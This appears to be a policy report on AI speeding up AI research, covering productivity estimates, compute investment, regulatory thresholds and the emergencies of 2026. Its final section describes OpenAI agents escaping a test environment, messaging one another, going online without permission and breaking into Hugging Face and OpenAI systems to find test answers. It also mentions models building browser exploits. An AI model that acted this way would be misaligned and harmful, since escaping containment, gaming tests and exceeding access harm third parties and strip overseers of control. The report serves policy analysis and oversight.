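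$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

times as productive. If AI writes almost twice as many lines as a person would for the same purpose, and helps less with the most important code, the figure falls to about two. His central estimate is 2.5, which is his personal view, and others at METR disagree with it.

With Redwood Research's weights, a gain of 2.8 makes algorithmic progress about 1.8 times as fast and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. That is close to METR's figure for all developers and well short of a doubling. To get from 2.8 to 10 without writing any more code, AI would have to make the other half of a researcher's work more than 12 times as productive. This half includes reading, planning, discussing results and deciding what to try next, where the evidence that AI helps is weakest.

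Kwa's data are from the spring, and Anthropic has had stronger models since. He also thinks a speedup of even 1.3 times on the other half is plausible, which would bring the total to 3.2 times. The gap between the two methods may therefore have narrowed, but it is large enough that agreement with a Slack poll is not sufficient support for a tenfold gain.

### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

Sceptics have two main reasons to doubt that the acceleration will continue. The first is that some parts of research will not speed up. Training runs take weeks, experiments have to wait for available computers, and people have to judge the results. As AI takes over the other work, these steps take up a growing share of the total time. OpenAI expects this to happen in its own research, and says computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

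Kwa has a partial answer. If coding and other research had to proceed in lockstep, researchers who spent half their time on code could use at most twice as much of it, however fast AI wrote it. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, which is evidence against such a strict bottleneck. Kwa's model also suggests that milder bottlenecks have not cancelled the gain, but it assumes that researchers spend their time sensibly. If they write more code because it has become fun, the rise in output is weaker evidence of a gain.

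Growth in computing power also eases the bottleneck on experiments. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by itself would raise research input by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. But METR's analysis of individual bottlenecks is redacted, so outsiders cannot check this conclusion either.

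The other reason is that ideas get harder to find. Suppose a company takes 12 months to double its algorithmic efficiency for the first time, and each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last. If better AI also lets the company work twice as fast each time, the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that less than seven. If instead the work doubles each time and the speed rises by only half, the next doubling takes 16 months and the one after that more than 21. The company uses AI to improve AI in both cases, but progress keeps accelerating only in the first, and even then the company would eventually run short of computing power.

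Nobody has published reliable values for these two quantities. Cotra writes in her subtitle that if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Her argument about diminishing returns gives a reason it might not compound. If the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate, AI has to provide more and more help just to hold progress at twice the old pace. Even a constant pace at that level would be bad for slow institutions, but the amount they had to catch up on each year would stay fixed.

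### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second developer's data became public in late November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before further training, and lower is better. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, uses the equivalent term log-perplexity. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most methods in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so this single number follows progress better than a collection of tests.

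OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

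*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This is surprising because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in computing power. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about three years at the old rate and in five or six months at the new one.

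AI is unlikely to have started the acceleration, though it may well have contributed to the later models. The research behind a model released in February 2026 mostly took place in 2025, and OpenAI reports that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. Agents did not work more hours than people until June.

A backlog of research adopted all at once would explain the start better. A company may have many ideas for improving pretraining that it has tested only on a small scale, because a full training run is too expensive to try each one. When it builds a new generation of models, it can adopt several years of these ideas together. Loss then falls steeply even though research has not sped up. The same would happen if OpenAI had neglected pretraining for a while and then returned to it.

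There are signs of such a pause. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered loss by 0.08, equal to about three and a half years of progress at 0.022 per year, so most of the slow period came after GPT-4. During that time OpenAI was improving its models in other ways. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining.

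This also helps to explain why the capability indices changed much less than loss, which changed sevenfold. METR's figures for the indices are 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 across developers. An index includes gains from every stage of development, so it kept rising while loss barely moved. When pretraining sped up again, it added to growth that was already fast. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, among downloadable reasoning models with equal loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of all such downloadable models. Roughly half of the progress at that frontier therefore did not depend on better pretraining.

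New methods can speed up progress without any help from AI, as reasoning models did in the acceleration that Epoch AI found around 2024. The steeper slope in OpenAI's loss data may also reflect a new method. The data has only 13 points, so one or two unusual models could change the slope considerably.

If delayed research is the main cause of the fall in loss, the fall should slow during 2027 as the backlog runs out. Pachocki thinks a series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. If AI systems supply those advances, loss should keep falling at least as fast.

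### Forecasts of automated research

OpenAI says it met its goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company's target is not a neutral forecast, but by its own account OpenAI met the last one on time. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to full recursive self-improvement.

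Outside forecasters have had to revise their views. In the spring, Redwood Research's essay gave a median of four years until AI could automate coding and five until it matched people at AI research. Its author guessed that AI was then making Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, which by the essay's formula would speed up overall progress by less than 20%. He wrote that he would shorten the medians to 1.3 and 2.5 years if he came to believe the true factor was four. METR's finding, if right, implies a factor of at least four, unless labour matters more to progress than he assumed.

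Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures for AI's share of the work. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Mowshowitz thinks the current speed-up is several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Todd's dates assume that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as those AI already does. They may be harder, since companies tend to automate the easiest tasks first. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers told it of "signs of life" there.

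The range of forecasts matters more to institutions than any single date. If AI research is automated at the end of 2027, a legislature that starts work now has about one year, and few AI laws have gone from proposal to enforcement that quickly. Under Redwood Research's older median forecasts, the legislature would have until around 2030 or 2031.

### The missing data

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. The centre notes that the public depends almost entirely on the information companies choose to release.

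The most informative data series would show how much training compute a company needs to reach a fixed level of capability, covering every model it trains and dating each from the day its own staff could use it. This would distinguish the effects of better algorithms from those of larger training runs, and it would include the models that matter most to the company's research before the public sees them. METR has seen internal estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but could not publish them. Companies could give the figures to a regulator or an auditor in confidence, or publish them a few months later, when they would be less useful to competitors.

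Separating AI's contribution from everyone else's requires an experiment. Developers refuse to give up AI altogether, but a company could give a new internal model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a month before the others. It could then count how many improvements from each half survived testing and went into the next large training run. Counting lines of code or asking people how they feel would not be enough. Randomly varying how much computing power teams have for experiments would show whether labour's weight is nearer 0.3 or 0.7, and so how much further acceleration to expect from better AI researchers.

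The same records would show whether improvements are getting harder to find. If the total agent and staff time needed for each successful improvement grows faster than AI speeds up the work, the acceleration should fade. If it grows more slowly, each generation of models should arrive sooner than the one before.

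## What does investment buy, and how does it press on governments?

AI research needs computing power, and most of the money companies invest in AI pays for it. In the emergency argument, this spending is supposed to keep capabilities growing and make governments reluctant to restrain the companies.

### From money to computing power

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to a Financial Times count cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, or 76% to 80% more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) breaks down the 2026 figure by company, using their October earnings reports: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta.

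None of the four has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the total is likely to reach a trillion dollars. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, analysts' average forecast of spending by the large cloud companies rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then barely grows, staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030.

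Spending doesn't translate directly into computing power. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to higher memory chip prices, and that money buys no extra capacity. About 35% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to data centres, and the rest went to servers and networking equipment.

In Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Hints of a further slowdown are statistically insignificant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

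The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Running a model depends heavily on how fast chips can move data in and out of memory and between one another, and newer chips are much better at this. In an emergency, the capacity to run agents may matter more than the capacity to train them, because it determines how many copies of a capable agent can work at once.

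The companies that develop the models have also increased their investment. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, also by You, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

Only a small part of such a budget goes on the final training run of any one model. An Nvidia H100 chip, for example, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours and, at $2 an hour, cost about $140 million, or roughly 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the quarter. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments and other models. Epoch AI found a similar pattern at OpenAI in 2024, when most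 of the company's research computing went on experiments and unreleased models.

### How much of the progress comes from better methods

Companies pay for both computing power and better methods, but the two respond differently to a cut in spending.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that his fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point on X.

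The disclosure is surprising. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. If that figure had grown fivefold a year, the rate that Bengio and colleagues gave for the largest runs, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> after three years. Most of this year's Claude models used less than a twenty-fifth as much. The fivefold trend may still describe the largest runs, but it doesn't reliably show how much computation a capable model needs.

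Methods also play a large role in outside estimates. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the rate the CFG researchers used. The sixfold estimate is based on models' scores on many tests, so it can include gains from reinforcement learning, which may explain some of the difference.

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, have improved this way without better pretraining. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

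Kaplan and McCandlish work for the same company, and the claim that it does more with less makes the company look good. But Kaplan has seen the actual compute figures, which outsiders have had to guess.

### If spending stopped growing

Suppose that capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, as in Cotra's calculation. If compute grows by a factor *c* each year and efficiency by a factor *s*, the share of progress that would remain after compute stopped growing is

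$$\frac{\ln s}{\ln s + \ln c}$$

The table applies this to METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Yearly growth of compute before the stall | Yearly gain in efficiency | Progress that remains | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times (largest training runs) | 3 times | 41% | 8.9 months |
| 5 times | 6 times | 53% | 6.8 months |
| 2.5 times (chip sales) | 3 times | 55% | 6.6 months |
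| 2.5 times | 6 times | 66% | 5.4 months |

If training compute stopped growing, progress would slow back to roughly METR's original estimate, with time horizons doubling every seven months. Legislators would gain some time, but horizons would still grow about sixfold during an 18-month delay.

The table probably overstates what better methods could do alone, since researchers need computing power to find them. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power. After accounting for this, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, whereas METR had guessed 80%.

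Tadepalli uses Redwood Research's formula, in which research computing has a weight of 0.45. If that computing had been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stayed flat, algorithmic progress after one year would run at

$$2.5^{-0.45} \approx 0.66$$

of the rate it would otherwise have reached. After two years it would run at 0.44 of that rate. A company could delay the effect by moving computers from customers to researchers, at the cost of revenue.

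Some improvements also help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> operations but four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. If training runs stopped growing, developers would miss some of the gains that past estimates of algorithmic progress include. Davidson thinks this effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

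Better methods also make it cheaper for others to catch up. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM 5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model analyzed security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received, and built working attacks from them without human help. It failed against Chrome, and the experiments took place offline. Still, attackers could keep using the model even if the investment boom ended, because it has already been built and released.

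### Can the spending continue?

Electricity is one limit on what investment can buy. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World. The agency attributes about three-quarters of the increase to AI facilities. It says slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back growth. It also says planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support.

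This projection is hard to reconcile with recent growth in computing power. Suppose AI facilities used 100 of the 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Adding three-quarters of the projected increase would bring them to about 490 by 2030, or 37% growth a year. For computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the work chips do per unit of electricity would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it has historically grown by about 40% a year. At that rate, computing power would grow a little less than twofold a year, so either growth will slow or the agency's projection is too low.

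Companies are still managing to build very large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record power capacity at a single site doubles every ten months. But Microsoft lowered its 2026 budget by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power. Where equipment is the bottleneck, a modest fall in funding might shorten the queue for equipment without reducing what gets built.

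Cash is also becoming scarce. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September, 70% less than a year earlier. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's went from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion. Raising capital spending from about $730 billion to a trillion would take another $270 billion a year, more than four times their current combined free cash flow, which they would have to earn or borrow. *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*, in The Daily Upside, reports that analysts at the rating agency Moody's have warned that spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at the four companies, as well as at Oracle and CoreWeave.

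Investors have become nervous. In late October, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had the worst trading day in its history, losing almost 13% of its value, about $500 billion, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the main index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. After another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua.

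So far share prices have fallen, but investment has not. The big companies pay for data centres from their earnings and by borrowing, and when they reported in October they had barely changed their plans for 2026. But those reports came before the worst of the fall, so the next ones, in early 2027, will be a better test. Companies that depend on raising new money, including the developers of some of the most capable models, are more exposed.

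### How soon a cut would show

Even a sharp cut in investment would take a long time to affect the models. Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. It expects its servers to last about six years, so the chips already in use would keep working.

The total stock of computing power would also go on growing. If sales have been rising 2.5-fold a year, a further year of sales at today's rate adds

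$$\ln 2.5 \approx 92\%$$

to everything sold so far, ignoring chips that wear out. So if sales stopped rising tomorrow, the stock would still nearly double within a year. If they fell by half overnight, it would grow by 46%. A developer that couldn't pay its cloud bills would lose capacity sooner, but another company could then rent the same computers.

Training and testing a new model takes additional months. A cut in chip orders this December would probably have little effect on models released before mid-2027.

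Recognising the effect would take longer still. Suppose the doubling time of time horizons rises from 3.6 months to 6.8. After six months, the best agents' horizon would be shorter by a factor of 1.7 than it would otherwise have been, and METR's estimate for a single model can easily be wrong by more than that. After a year, the difference would be about threefold and much easier to see. A government might therefore not have clear evidence until 2028 that the fall in investment had slowed AI, so it would be far too early for officials to relax when the market fell.

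### Economic dependence

A government may hesitate to regulate an industry that is keeping its economy growing. The four companies' spending in 2026 equals more than 2% of US GDP, although some of it is abroad. But the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimates that building data centres has so far raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imported equipment. He puts the figure at about 0.6% when he includes the effect of higher share prices. He calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

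By Furman's figures, the United States would lose less than a third of an ordinary year's growth if both effects disappeared. That loss would be unwelcome, but it is far too small to leave a government no choice. However, half of the combined effect comes from the stock market, where a rule that frightened investors could do visible damage in a day while its benefits took years to appear. Officials may fear being blamed for a market fall more than they fear the lost output.

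A crash could make regulation either less or more likely. A government might spare a weakened industry further costs, or voters might demand controls on companies that had lost the public's savings. Congress passed much stricter banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, but it took until 2010, almost two years, even though the public was angry.

### Campaign and lobbying money

AI companies and their investors have also begun to spend heavily on American elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wants national rules light enough not to slow the industry. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress.

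Some of the money supports AI safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour them. Lobbying budgets are smaller, but those of the developers have grown quickly. OpenAI disclosed spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying in 2024, but that covered all its interests, not only AI.

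These sums are tiny compared with the investments they protect. Together, the four largest spenders put $125 million into capital investment about every hour and a half, so the industry could multiply its political budget many times if it thought a law threatened its plans.

It is harder to say whether the money works, but lobbying may affect the content of laws more than their number. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, which suggests that the industry cannot simply buy inaction. But California's governor signed his state's law only after vetoing a stronger one that much of the industry had opposed. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the narrower law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI's AI this year, and that Scott Wiener, the state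 senator who wrote both bills, considers this a mistake.

### Rivalry with China

The fear of losing to China makes private investment look like a national asset, and companies can present almost any cost to them as help for a rival. But the United States has a large lead in computing power. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *AI chips* adds that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

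Better methods can make up for a sevenfold lead in computing power. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with a seventh of the computing power can match today's leader in about 13 months. If it improves threefold a year, that takes about 22 months. Chinese developers can reach that level sooner by also copying American methods as these become known.

The pressure on governments is real but often exaggerated. A safety test that delays a release by a month uses up little of a lead in hardware. A long halt by one country alone would use up much more, and would matter most if researchers elsewhere kept improving their methods. Reporting rules barely reduce the lead, so protecting the lead over China is a weak reason to oppose them.

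### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic's preparations to list its shares add a newer pressure. Investors in a listed company see its results every quarter, and they may sell if it postpones a profitable model for safety reasons. If the share price fell as a result, managers and employees who hold shares would lose money too. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its stated mission against shareholders' returns, but this doesn't stop shareholders from selling.

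Going public also forces a company to disclose things it might prefer to keep private, because securities law makes it risky to hide a serious danger from investors. Cotra notes, for example, that Anthropic warned in its filing for the share sale that it might soon cross its own acceleration threshold. Regulators who lack the power to demand such information can read it in the filing.

There is no sign yet that the planned sale has made Anthropic hurry. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov mentions that the company has postponed a pretraining run until January 2027. But it did so before it had to answer to public shareholders, and a delay of a few weeks is only a mild test of its resolve.

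### The budgets of public institutes

Public bodies that test frontier models have far less money than the companies that build them. Britain's AI Security Institute, the best funded, has had about £66 million a year. In 2024 Congress gave the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up to $10 million, and Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years.

Anthropic spent more than $100 million a day on computing in the third quarter. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of the British institute's annual budget in less than a day and the American institute's in about two and a quarter hours.

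A public institute doesn't need to match that spending, because testing a model costs much less than building it. A small METR team took eleven weeks to examine Anthropic's research, and Epoch AI's experiments with Firefox cost a few thousand dollars in computing. An institute most needs access to unreleased models, and people who can use that access well.

Money still limits how many of those people an institute can hire and how many models it can test at once. The numbers of agents and releases are rising faster than the institutes' budgets. An institute that can examine one developer thoroughly may have nobody free when two others release new models in the same week. It also has no staff in reserve, so in an emergency it would have to take people off ordinary testing.

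### Local opposition to data centres

Investment also creates opponents. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that they sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B found only one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

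Shares fell two days after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Reuters listed the victory among the reasons, because it might slow the construction of data centres.

These votes show that a local government can resist companies with enormous budgets, but they do little to prepare anyone for an emergency. Refusing a data centre does not change how safe the models are, and the company may build elsewhere. It would take many refusals to affect AI, and the effect would come late, since a site rejected this year might not have opened until 2028.

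### Laws that depend on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. A regulator can't measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, but a developer can calculate the compute in advance. For the main training run of a typical language model, a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, needs about 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

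That model would fall under the EU's AI Act but not California's SB 53. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. SB 53 covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. As GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains, SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and gives public bodies ways to check their claims.

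Based on Kaplan's disclosure, most of the Claude models released this year appear to be below California's threshold. backslashN quotes Anthropic's statement that many used "considerably less" than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and notes McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes later stages of training. SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report before releasing such a model, and might not require it to report an incident involving one.

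The immediate gap is smaller than this suggests. Nesov points out that "most" allows the largest models to be exceptions, and guesses that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These are the models whose escape or misuse would worry officials most. A single model above the threshold also makes Anthropic a frontier developer, so its general duties still apply. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of the others.

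The thresholds will get worse with time. If a capability needs *C*<sub>0</sub> operations today and efficiency improves by a factor *s* each year, then after *t* years it needs

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{s^t}$$

Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The table shows how long it would be before a developer could train an equally capable model while staying below each threshold.

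| Threshold | If efficiency improves 3 times a year | If it improves 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| California, 10<sup>26</sup> | 12 months | 7 months |
| European Union, 10<sup>25</sup> | 37 months | 23 months |

Nesov thinks methods introduced in 2026 may already have closed the first gap. If so, a new company could build a model as capable as Fable 5 and have no obligations under California's SB 53, even if its revenue were large.

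Lowering the thresholds each year would keep pace with better methods, but the thresholds would eventually cover university laboratories and small companies. If methods improve sixfold a year, California's threshold would have to fall to about 10<sup>22</sup> within five years. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new Act, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. A California state department will review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

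A company's spending might be a better trigger for regulation than the compute used to train each model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies according to features such as their total spending on AI research. A company spending billions a quarter on computing would be covered however efficiently it trained its models, and its accounts would be easier to audit than its training runs. Such a rule would miss a small group that had copied the methods or stolen the weights, so a government would still need a way to deal with dangerous models whose owners had spent little.

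## How much warning did the emergencies of 2026 give?

Warning time depends on how long a dangerous ability takes to cause harm once some model has it. Three events in 2026 give a rough idea of that time. In April, Anthropic held back a model because it was too good at hacking. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. In September, an OpenAI agent got past its restrictions again, and the company stopped training its best models for the second time in under three months.

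### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. Anthropic noticed the danger and decided how to respond before any outsider could use the model in an attack.

In May, Rosen and Covino wrote in *After Mythos* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reportedly shown abilities similar to those of Anthropic's restricted model. On 9 June, after about two months of full restriction, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as the restricted one, for general use. According to its announcement, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

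Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Better exploitation is dangerous even without better discovery, because many organisations take weeks to install a fix, and an attacker who can quickly turn a known flaw into a working attack can strike before they do.

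Extrapolating from earlier models would have predicted this level of exploitation around November, but it arrived sooner. Defenders still had months before attackers could use the ability freely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. During the test, agents running on those models escaped their closed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. METR counted about 700 agents in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

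The dates come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for others, and agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to a hacking test and decide not to stop the test |
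| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 9–13 July | Agents carry out the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
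| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the attack began on 9 July. OpenAI says Hugging Face's own systems were broken into on 11 July, after two days of activity elsewhere.

OpenAI thus had 14 days between the first alarm and the break-in, or more than six weeks counting from what its own team saw in late May. On 27 June, staff completed the first two stages of a response by noticing the activity and tracing it to the right test, but they then made the wrong decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

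Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen messages in May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But stopping the test on 27 June might not have been enough. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken over an internal service, and it restarted the hacking tests two days later.

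Hugging Face had no warning. It detected the intrusion between 11 and 13 July, though published accounts differ on the exact date. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That was about a week before it learned where the attack came from, which supports Gomez and colleagues' point that responders to an outbreak can act before they know its cause.

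But Hugging Face could only protect its own systems. Nobody could switch the agents off until OpenAI recognised the source, and the agents then broke into OpenAI's own research systems from 13 to 19 July. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but the breakthrough came when the two companies compared their findings and saw the same stolen credentials in both investigations.

Hugging Face, the victim, also had trouble getting help from AI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and finished the work in hours when it would usually take days. A hospital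 without such a model ready, or without staff who could run one, would have lost the time that Hugging Face saved.

### When OpenAI first halted training

News reports give different dates for OpenAI's first halt, partly because the company stopped different things at different times. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI "would pause" some training. Other reports put the halt in July.

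OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the announcement of 18 August, describes two measures. Immediately after the attack, the company paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The technical report adds that on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the attack.

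Another slowdown followed on 7 August, when OpenAI found that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, so this slowdown was separate from the first halt.

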